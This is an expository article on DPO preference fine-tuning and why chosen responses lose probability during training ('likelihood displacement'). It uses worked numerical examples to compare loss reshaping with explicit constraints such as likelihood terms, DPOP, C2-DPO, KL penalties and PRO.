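# Whether reshaping the DPO loss can stop chosen responses from losing probability without an explicit constraint

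## DPO, falling chosen likelihood, and the two kinds of repair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response that a human or AI rater preferred, and a rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' preferences, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO drops the separate reward model and replaces reinforcement learning with an ordinary classification loss.

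DPO training is designed to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but it often makes the chosen response less probable too. The gap then grows only because the rejected response's probability falls faster. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect and, if so, how to fix it. Some add a second term to the objective to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, while others think reshaping the loss on the same pairs is enough. One particular step in the derivation of the loss makes it possible for the chosen response to lose probability.

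### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ for the rejected one. RLHF usually assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

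$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The second ingredient is a policy $\pi$, meaning the model's probability distribution over responses to each prompt. RLHF looks for a policy that earns high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts:

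$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and $\beta$ controls how strongly departures from the reference are penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and an unpenalised policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

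This problem has an exact solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) + \beta\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi_r$, which brings the KL term to zero. However, $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response.

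The DPO derivation gets round this by solving the same formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Now substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once for the chosen response and once for the rejected one. It depends on the prompt alone, so the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can report about its own text, and maximising the likelihood of the raters' choices gives the DPO loss for a model with parameters $\theta$:

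$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss has no separate KL term, and the KL penalty remains only in the factor $\beta$ and the division by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The cancellation makes DPO need less computation, but it also makes the loss depend on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses only through their ratio. Halving both probabilities and giving the freed probability to other responses therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

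### Margin, level and displacement

A response's log-ratio, written $\rho_\theta$ in the loss above, is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy. The margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. The level is the chosen response's log-ratio taken alone. Both start at zero, since training starts from the reference policy, and a negative level means that the chosen response has lost probability since then. (Many papers plot the log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ and call it the implicit reward. The sign is the same.)

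An invented example shows how loosely the loss ties the two together. A user asks whether they can take two medicines together, and the model has only four possible answers. The rater chose "No, do not combine them" over "No, never". With $\beta$ set to 1, we can compare three ways training might end.

| | Start | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "No, do not combine them" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
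| Rejected: "No, never" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Same advice in other words | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.30 |
| Opposite advice: "Yes, that is fine" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Level | 0 | +0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In Run A, the chosen answer's probability doubles and the rejected answer's halves. In Runs B and C, the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to an eighth of its starting value. The ratio of chosen to rejected probability grows fourfold in all three runs, so the margin is $\log 4$ and the loss is the same in each.

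Which ending occurs depends on how the updates travel through the network. For a single pair with margin $m$, the direction of a training step is

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Rafailov and colleagues describe the first gradient in the bracket as raising the likelihood of the chosen response and the second as lowering the likelihood of the rejected one. Each description is correct for its term alone, but both terms act on the same parameters with equal weight. When the two responses are similar, a step that lowers the likelihood of the rejected one tends to lower that of the chosen one too.

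Pal and colleagues described the effect in *Smaug* in February 2024, and two papers from that April cite them. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with correct worked solutions as the chosen responses. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of those solutions fell, most clearly when the model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training to reproduce given texts, on the same solutions. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and co-workers, showed a similar decline on summaries of Reddit posts with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. Without prior SFT, the average log-ratio showed little trend and stayed above zero for the chosen responses. The original DPO recipe starts from an SFT model and, where none exists, makes one by training on the chosen responses,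 so ordinary practice creates the conditions in which the decline was clearest.

The name and the definition came in October, when Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called the effect likelihood displacement. Take a model before training, $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and after it, $\theta_{\text{fin}}$, and suppose that training did lower the preference loss. Displacement occurred on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if the average log-probability of the chosen responses went down:

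$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w\mid x).$$

The chosen response in a single pair has lost probability if $\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w\mid x) < \ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w\mid x)$. When the reference policy is the initial model, this means that the pair's level, $\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w\mid x) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, is negative. If chosen responses have lost log-probability on average, the average level is negative.

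The two versions can disagree. If nine chosen responses gain a little probability and the tenth loses a lot, the dataset shows displacement even though nine of the ten pairs do not. A few large gains can also hide many small losses. The definition also omits the rejected response, although researchers usually observe both responses losing probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) describes a more severe case, in which both probabilities approach zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses also dropped sharply on test data.

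### What "degraded" can mean

Saying that DPO degrades the chosen response conflates three claims. The first is that a particular text in the dataset has become less probable. The second is that the model now generates worse answers, which can be tested by measuring accuracy or by having judges compare outputs on new prompts. The third is that probability has moved to harmful answers.

A lower probability for the chosen text does not necessarily mean worse output. In the GSM8K experiment, plain DPO raised test accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8% while the chosen solutions lost probability. DPO with an added likelihood term, trained on the same pairs, reached 73.1%, and the chosen solutions gained probability. This comparison alone does not establish that the fall in probability limited plain DPO's accuracy. *AIPO* (2024), which studies preference training repeated over several rounds, found that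 a variant called α-DPO kept improving although the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. The paper still added a likelihood term to its final objective because the fall might be harmful.

A rising margin doesn't prove that the model's output is better, either. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study how often a policy shifts the probability ratio between two responses toward the one raters preferred. They point out that both responses may lose probability even when the ratio shifts this way, and that a good score on their measure does not establish that the model generates better answers.

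Razin and colleagues classify displacement by where the lost probability goes, which is what matters for users. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite. Run B in the table is benign and Run C is catastrophic, but their levels, margins and losses agree to the last digit. Distinguishing them therefore requires looking at the other responses, because a plot of chosen log-probabilities would be the same for both.

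Both catastrophic and benign displacement seem to occur. The catastrophic cases include a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" that became much more likely to answer "Yes", and a safety run that cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, because DPO and its relatives have improved performance there, but they did not trace where the probability went. They also concede that it is hard to describe which responses gain probability unless the answers are easy to sort, as refusals are.

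### Reshaping the loss or adding a constraint

Most of the proposed repairs fit one template. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, take it from earlier work by Yuan and colleagues. With $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(z_w,z_l) = \ell\big(h_w(z_w) - h_l(z_l) - c\big) + \Lambda(z_w).$$

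The functions $h_w$ and $h_l$ transform the two log-probabilities, $c$ is a constant offset, and the outer function $\ell$ turns the resulting difference into a loss. The optional last term, $\Lambda$, depends only on the chosen response. The table below shows DPO and five related objectives in this form: identity preference optimization (IPO), simple preference optimization (SimPO), contrastive preference optimization (CPO), sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC-HF), and DPO with a negative log-likelihood term (DPO+NLL), which Pang and colleagues used.

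| Objective | Outer function $\ell(u)$ | Transform of each log-probability | Offset $c$ | Chosen-only term $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | times $\beta$ | from the reference policy | none |
| IPO | $(u-\lambda)^2$ | unchanged | from the reference policy | none |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | times $\beta$, divided by length | a fixed target $\gamma$ | none |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | times $\beta$ | 0 | $-\lambda z_w$ |
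| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\gamma-u)$ | unchanged | 0 | $-\lambda z_w$ |
| DPO+NLL | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | times $\beta$ | from the reference policy | $-\alpha z_w$, divided by length |

Loss reshaping means changing the outer function, the transforms, the offset or the weights on the two log-probabilities, without adding a separate term. An explicit constraint is a separate term or condition that keeps the chosen response's probability, or the whole distribution, near a target. Under these working definitions, IPO and SimPO are reshaped losses, while CPO, SLiC-HF and DPO+NLL contain a constraint. A KL penalty added back to DPO would also count as a constraint, although it falls outside the template because it involves responses other than the pair.

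A loss that depends only on the margin, such as DPO or IPO, therefore takes the same value in Runs A, B and C, whatever its outer function. A reshaped loss can distinguish Run A from the other two only if it depends on more than the margin. It can do so by weighting the two log-probabilities differently, or by passing both through the same nonlinear transform, so that equal shifts in the two no longer cancel. Such a loss may still not favour Run A.

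*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) justifies calling an added likelihood term a constraint, even though it looks like more training on good examples. Suppose we minimise the DPO loss subject to a floor on the average chosen log-probability, $\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)] \ge c$. Moving this condition into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, up to a constant. In practice people set $\lambda$ by hand instead of solving for it. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. A hand-set multiplier pushes the chosen log-probability up but does not guarantee any particular floor.

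The medicine example shows how much the outcome depends on that number. With a coefficient of 1 on the likelihood term, and ignoring response length, the combined loss is 2.30 at the start, 1.14 in Run A and 2.53 in Runs B and C. Training that steadily lowers the combined loss on this pair cannot end in B or C, because their loss is higher than at the start. With a coefficient of 0.5, the loss is 1.50 at the start and 1.37 in Runs B and C, so training could end in either run, where the chosen answer has lost probability. The likelihood term does not distinguish B from C at either setting, because the chosen answer has the same probability in both.

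*Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise says that the likelihood term succeeds only if its coefficient is large enough, and warns that a term which dominates the updates raises the risk of overfitting. It also interprets the term as a forward KL divergence between the distribution of chosen responses and the model. The term therefore pulls the model toward the chosen data, and it keeps pushing up the probability of a chosen response even after that probability has returned to its reference value.

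Several methods are hard to classify as either a reshaped loss or an explicit constraint. Token-level DPO (TDPO), for example, computes a KL divergence between the reference and the trained model along each response and puts it inside the sigmoid. This term penalizes drift, but because it is part of the margin, a further fall in the rejected log-probability can offset it.

A repair that changes the divergence is even harder to classify. Pipano and colleagues return to the RLHF objective and replace the KL penalty with an f-divergence, a distance of the form $\sum_i q_i f(p_i/q_i)$ between distributions $p$ and $q$. For suitable functions $f$, the same derivation works and gives a loss with $\beta f'(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ where DPO has $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$, whose derivative is $\log t + 1$. The ones cancel when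 the loss subtracts the rejected term from the chosen term, which leaves DPO. The new loss differs from DPO only in its transforms, so its form makes it a reshaping, but it is derived from a different penalty on how far the whole distribution moves from the reference. They choose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$ and call the resulting loss SquaredPO. It behaves like DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as a response's probability falls.

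Other objectives drop the shared margin and give each response its own loss. DIL-BCE, a version of direct imitation learning (DIL), adds $\log(1+e^{-\text{level}})$ for the chosen response to $\log(1+e^{\text{log-ratio}})$ for the rejected one. In the medicine example, this loss is 0.81 in Run A and 1.22 in Runs B and C, so it is lower when the chosen answer gains probability. As under a constraint, the chosen response has a separate term, but here that term is half of the preference loss rather than an addition to it. Reward calibration, proposed by Chen and colleagues, leaves the value of the loss unchanged and rescales the gradients, multiplying the chosen log-probability's gradient by some factor and the rejected one's by the inverse. The loss formula is therefore still that of plain DPO. If such methods can be classed as either reshaping or constraint, part of the dispute between reshapers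 and constrainers may be about terminology.

Researchers have given four answers. The first is that DPO needs an explicit constraint, and the model case is Pang and colleagues, who found the added likelihood term necessary in their reasoning experiments. The second is that reshaping the loss is enough. Pipano and colleagues state this view most clearly and look for divergences whose losses resist displacement, while Chen and colleagues try to prevent displacement by rebalancing the two updates. The third, from Razin and colleagues, is that the outcome depends on the data and the model's internal geometry. In their account, pairs that the model represents as similar lower the chosen response's probability, and in their safety experiments, removing such pairs raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term did. The fourth is that the fall often needs no repair. This view is a small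 step beyond *From r to Q*, which argues that a fall should be expected after SFT on the chosen responses.

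## The case that an explicit constraint is needed

The DPO loss stays the same when the chosen and rejected log-ratios fall by equal amounts, and responses outside the pair can take up the probability that the pair loses. The loss can therefore be low however far the chosen response's probability has fallen. The argument for an explicit constraint is that something besides the loss must keep that probability from falling.

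The margin determines the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses only if the model can give no other answer. The two probabilities would then sum to one, and starting from even odds, a margin of $\log 4$ would force them to 0.8 and 0.2. Once a third answer is possible, the margin determines only the ratio between the two, and their combined probability can be almost anything.

Take the medicine question again, with new numbers and with every answer outside the pair lumped together.

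| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Rejected answer | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Level | 0 | +0.41 | −2.30 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| DPO loss, $\beta = 1$ | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The two answers the rater saw make up only 5% of the model's responses under Policy B, down from 80% under Policy A. The DPO loss is the same under both policies.

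### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, treat this as a matter of counting equations. They read DPO as a classifier that predicts which of two responses the rater preferred. Suppose the target is that the chosen response wins with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The loss is then at its minimum when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

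for every pair. That is one equation for two unknown probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$ the factor is 4, and every policy that makes the chosen answer four times as likely as the rejected one fits perfectly. In the medicine example these policies form a line that runs from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), with Policies A and B both on it. The line ends at the top because the two probabilities cannot sum to more than one. At the bottom, they can get as close to zero as they like.

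DPO itself uses $\varepsilon = 0$, so no finite margin minimizes its loss. In practice people stop training early, and Asadi and colleagues argue that the same freedom remains when they do. They also show that IPO amounts to choosing a softer target, which keeps the margin finite but still gives only one equation per pair.

Because the DPO loss does not determine the level of the two probabilities, they could rise as well as fall. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination and suggests why they tend to fall. After pretraining and fine-tuning, the model gives the chosen and rejected responses far more probability than meaningless text, so ordinary forgetting tends to lower both. The DPO gradient fades once the margin is large, and nothing then pushes the two probabilities back up. This explanation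 depends on how training behaves, so it is less certain than the algebra.

### Minimisers with almost no probability on the chosen responses

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a stronger result about what happens when DPO is trained to convergence. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter, so the model can set each probability freely. Each pair has only one label, so in the data the chosen response is preferred every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preferring one response with probability 1 requires an infinite difference in reward.

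So every global minimiser of the DPO loss sends every margin to infinity, whatever the value of $\beta$. A policy approaches the minimum exactly when the rejected responses' total probability goes to zero and each chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small. In the medicine example, a policy that gives the rejected answer zero probability is a minimiser whether it gives the chosen answer 0.99 or 0.0001, with the remainder going to other responses. Fisch and colleagues add that $\beta$ can slow the optimiser but cannot change where it ends up.

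The defense of these assumptions is that real datasets usually have one label per comparison, or a few at most, while models have billions of parameters. That makes infinite margins a realistic worry. The assumption of one parameter per response is harder to accept, because a language model shares its parameters among all responses. A normal training run also ends far from the global minimum.

Their second case allows some sharing. A bag-of-words model gives each word a weight and ignores word order, so that two responses containing the same word share its parameter. Imagine a vocabulary of four words, all equally likely at the start. The chosen response is "do not combine" and the rejected one is "please do combine". The words "do" and "combine" occur in both, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. DPO raises the weight of "not" to some value $t$ and lowers the weight of "please"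 to $-t$. The chosen response then has probability

$$\pi(\text{do not combine}) = \frac{e^{t}}{(2 + e^{t} + e^{-t})^{3}}.$$

This starts at 0.016, rises to 0.021 at $t = 1$, and falls to 0.002 at $t = 3$, when the response "not not not" has probability 0.75. Over the same period, the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ drops from 0.693 to 0.002, and its gradient keeps the same direction throughout.

Fisch and colleagues prove the general version for two responses of equal length. During training, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises, and probability moves toward strings made of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. As the example shows, the chosen response's probability can still rise for a while below that bound. The decline is faster when the two responses are similar, so stopping early enough to protect similar pairs may be too soon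 for pairs that differ more.

A bag-of-words model is much simpler than a transformer, which can learn that "not not not" is not a sentence. Still, the case shows that parameter sharing does not automatically keep the chosen response from losing probability, and here it shifts that probability to other responses.

### A penalty that covers only the pair

DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty over all responses, which should have ruled out Policy B.

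Asadi and colleagues answer by changing the starting point. Let $S$ be the set of responses in the data, and apply the penalty only to those:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{y}\pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

They prove that in any solution, the margin between two responses in $S$, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the difference between their rewards. The full KL penalty leads to the same relation. Substituting this relation into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss, so the loss follows from the truncated problem as well as the original one.

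The full and truncated penalties can lead to very different best policies. Suppose that the chosen answer and the "anything else" category both have reward 1.39, the rejected answer has reward 0, and $\beta = 1$. With the full penalty, the best policy gives the chosen answer probability 0.57, the rejected answer 0.14 and everything else 0.29. With the truncated penalty, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.82, although the margin is $\log 4$ in both cases.

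The reason is that a partial sum of this kind no longer measures distance. Taken alone, the term $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is smallest when $\pi$ is about 37% of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the truncated penalty rewards moving probability out of the pair. If $\hat r$ is the highest reward outside $S$ and is large enough for outside responses to get some probability, the proof gives the log-ratio of a response in $S$ as

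$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)-\hat r}{\beta} - 1.$$

The chosen response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\hat r$ by more than $\beta$. Nearly every possible text lies outside the pair, and some of those texts will usually be about as good, so Asadi and colleagues conclude that both responses in a pair are likely to lose probability. Their theorem shows that the DPO loss is the same for both problems, but not that gradient descent from the reference policy moves toward the solution of the truncated problem.

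Guo and colleagues find the lost penalty inside the DPO loss itself. Consider one comparison in which the first response wins with probability $p$, and let $m$ be the difference between the two implicit rewards. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m) = -\left(p-\tfrac12\right)m + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(m))\big) + \log 2,$$

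where $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. Now average over pairs of responses drawn from a distribution $\mu$. Up to a constant that does not depend on the trained model, the first part becomes $-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, in which $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn response, minus one half. It raises well-liked responses and lowers disliked ones, each on its own account. The second part contains no preference labels. It is zero when all log-ratios are equal, and if $\mu$ covers every possible response, that happens only when the policy equals the reference.

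The full DPO loss contains a regulariser that holds the whole distribution near the reference. The practical version estimates this regulariser from the labelled pair alone, where it only encourages the two log-ratios to stay close to each other. In the medicine example, that comparison contributes 0.22 under both policies. Comparisons with "anything else" would distinguish the policies. Comparing the chosen response with anything else gives 0.004 under Policy A and 1.26 under Policy B, while comparing the rejected response with anything else gives 0.17 under Policy A and 1.94 under Policy B.

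Guo and colleagues show that if the regulariser is complete and an optimal policy exists, that policy multiplies the reference probability of every unlabelled response by the same factor $C$. The factor is larger than $C$ for preferred responses and smaller for dispreferred ones. Policy B violates this, because the probability of its chosen answer shrinks to a tenth while everything else grows almost fivefold. When a prompt has only one pair, the chosen response has the largest factor. Since probabilities must sum to one, that factor must exceed 1, so the chosen response gains probability. If a prompt has several preferred responses, one of them could still lose probability.

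These results hold at the optimum, for a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. Fisch and colleagues study a squared loss that fits the margin of each pair to a reward model's score difference. With a single pair, this loss, like DPO, does not determine the level. If the pairs cover all possible responses, however, the loss's minimiser is the correct RLHF policy, including its level. A margin-only loss can therefore fix the level if it has enough comparisons, but ordinary preference data contain far too few.

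### Terms aimed at the chosen response

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. Before scaling by $\lambda$, the term is 0.51 under Policy A and 3.22 under Policy B, so any positive $\lambda$ breaks the tie.

A term that breaks the tie doesn't necessarily prevent a fall, but it does give a rough guarantee. The DPO loss starts at $\log 2$ and cannot go below zero, so if the combined loss ends no higher than it began, the average level cannot be lower than $-(\log 2)/\lambda$. In a typical case, a chosen response can lose at most half its probability with $\lambda = 1$, and at most a factor of about a thousand with $\lambda = 0.1$. Pang and colleagues divide their likelihood term by the length of the response, so the limit applies to the average token, and the probability of a 100-token solution could fall very far without breaching it. Their chosen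 solutions gained probability anyway, so in practice the term's steady upward push seems to matter more than the guarantee.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, use a push that weakens as the chosen response recovers. Their anchor is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_w) - \delta\big),$$

with $\delta = 0$ by default. It is large when the level is negative and fades when the level is well above zero. They trained two models that answer questions about images, on 10,000 preference pairs. On MMHalBench, a test of how often such models invent things that are not in the picture, the 3-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 56% of answers after DPO and 42% after MDPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model the rates were 65% and 54%. But MDPO also adds a term that teaches the model to prefer the original image to a cropped one, so these gains cannot be credited to the anchor alone.

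DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response has lost probability. As Asadi and colleagues describe it, a penalty of $\max(0, -\text{level})$ goes inside the sigmoid. With $\beta = 1$ the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) - \max(0, -\rho_\theta(y_w))\big).$$

Policy A has a penalty of zero and a loss of 0.22. Policy B has a penalty of 2.30 and a loss of 1.25, which is now higher than the reference policy's loss of 0.69.

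Because the DPOP penalty is inside the sigmoid, the model can offset it by lowering the rejected response. When the level is negative, the expression in the brackets equals twice the level minus the rejected log-ratio, so a fall in the chosen response is offset if the rejected log-ratio falls twice as far. For example, if the chosen answer stays at 0.04 and the rejected answer drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the DPOP loss returns to 0.22, the same as under Policy A. With a larger penalty weight, the rejected response has to fall further, but it can still make up the difference. An SFT term outside the sigmoid does not have this weakness. The DPO loss cannot go below zero, so lowering the rejected response can offset only a limited increase in the SFT loss.

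### Terms that tie the pair to the reference

Asadi and colleagues supply the second equation directly. Their method, C-3DPO in the first version of the paper and C2-DPO in a later one, requires that

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l)) = \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))$$

for some monotonic function $\varphi$. The two probabilities can't then both fall or both rise. Combined with the equation from the DPO loss, this proves that the chosen response ends above its reference probability and the rejected one below.

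They try two choices of $\varphi$. With the identity function, the pair's total probability stays constant. In the medicine example the total is 0.80, so a four-to-one ratio gives the chosen answer 0.64 and the rejected one 0.16, and other answers keep their 0.20. With the logarithm, the two log-ratios must sum to zero, so the same four-to-one ratio doubles the chosen answer to 0.80 and halves the rejected one to 0.20, which leaves nothing for any other answer. Real responses have such tiny probabilities that the pair would not use up all the probability in this way. However, only the identity version prevents the chosen response from gaining more than the rejected response had at the start.

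The implemented method replaces the equation with a penalty. For the logarithmic version, this is

$$\lambda\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) + \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)^2.$$

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty, unlike the exact constraint, does not force the chosen probability up. Its strength depends on $\lambda$, which they set to 0.0002. At that value, the penalty adds 0.007 to the loss of Policy B in the medicine example, far too little to matter. Log-ratios are much larger for long responses, and if both fell by 100, the penalty would be 8.

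They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the model's answers with those of a DPO-trained model on 200 held-out prompts, and they averaged the results over ten random seeds. All four variants, which combine the two functions with a squared or an absolute penalty, beat DPO. The logarithmic ones did best, though they did not tune $\lambda$ separately for each variant. These results are decent evidence that the penalty helps in that setting, but we can't tell from an automatic judge's preferences whether the gain came from keeping the chosen responses probable.

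A KL penalty on the whole distribution goes further than either equation. Fisch and colleagues add $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the DPO loss, with the two distributions in the opposite order from RLHF's KL penalty. This penalty is an average over responses sampled from the reference policy, and it becomes large when the trained model gives those responses almost no probability.

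Fisch and colleagues interpret the sum of the DPO loss and the KL penalty as a form of pessimism. Many reward functions fit the preference data almost equally well, because increasing an already large margin barely lowers the DPO loss. Among these, the penalty favors one whose policy stays close to the reference. They tested this and related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using 30,000 training pairs chosen so that the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. Their main method, which fits the policy to a separate reward model and can include the same KL penalty, performed about as well as earlier methods on unbiased data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. They measured performance by reward under the model that had labelled the pairs, so the result concerns robustness to biased data more than the probability of the chosen summaries.

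The table below gives the values for the medicine example, with $\beta = 1$ and before any coefficient.

| Term or loss | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | 0.92 | 0.51 | 3.22 |
| MDPO anchor | 0.69 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| DPOP loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| C2-DPO penalty, logarithm, squared | 0 | 0.33 | 35.9 |
| C2-DPO penalty, identity, squared | 0 | 0.004 | 7.69 |
| KL from reference to policy | 0 | 0.19 | 2.09 |

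The policies differ on every row, but only the SFT term and the anchor also have a better value at Policy A than at the reference on their own. The C2-DPO and KL penalties are lowest at the reference, so they penalize change in general, and the direction of change has to come from the DPO loss.

### Restoring the regulariser approximately

Guo and colleagues' remedy, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), tries to restore the complete regulariser. Computing it exactly would require comparing every pair of possible responses. They estimate that sampling extra responses from the model would be 10 to 100 times slower than training, and a finite sample could bring the underdetermination back.

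PRO therefore merges all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so the method needs no new text. The regulariser is computed over the labelled responses and the hyper response. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the regulariser's strength, and for a suitable $\alpha$, an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist.

The medicine example already has this form, since "anything else" is a hyper response. In real text, though, a response of several hundred tokens has a minute probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both the trained model and the reference, and its log-ratio stays close to zero. Comparing a chosen response with it is then practically the same as penalising the chosen response's log-ratio for moving away from zero, so for long responses the comparison works much like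 an anchor on each labelled response.

The merger also limits PRO, because the regulariser depends on how much probability has left the pair but not on which answers received it. In the earlier medicine example, runs B and C both put 0.875 of the probability outside the pair, so the regulariser would be the same for both, even though one run is harmless and the other dangerous.

Guo and colleagues report that, in experiments, PRO reduces underdetermination and performs as well as DPO or better. It can also learn from single responses marked good or bad, and it did about as well with one good response for every hundred bad ones as with equal numbers of each. This imbalance is a harder test than ordinary preference pairs because a method that pushes down a hundred responses for each one it raises needs something to stop a general decline in probability.

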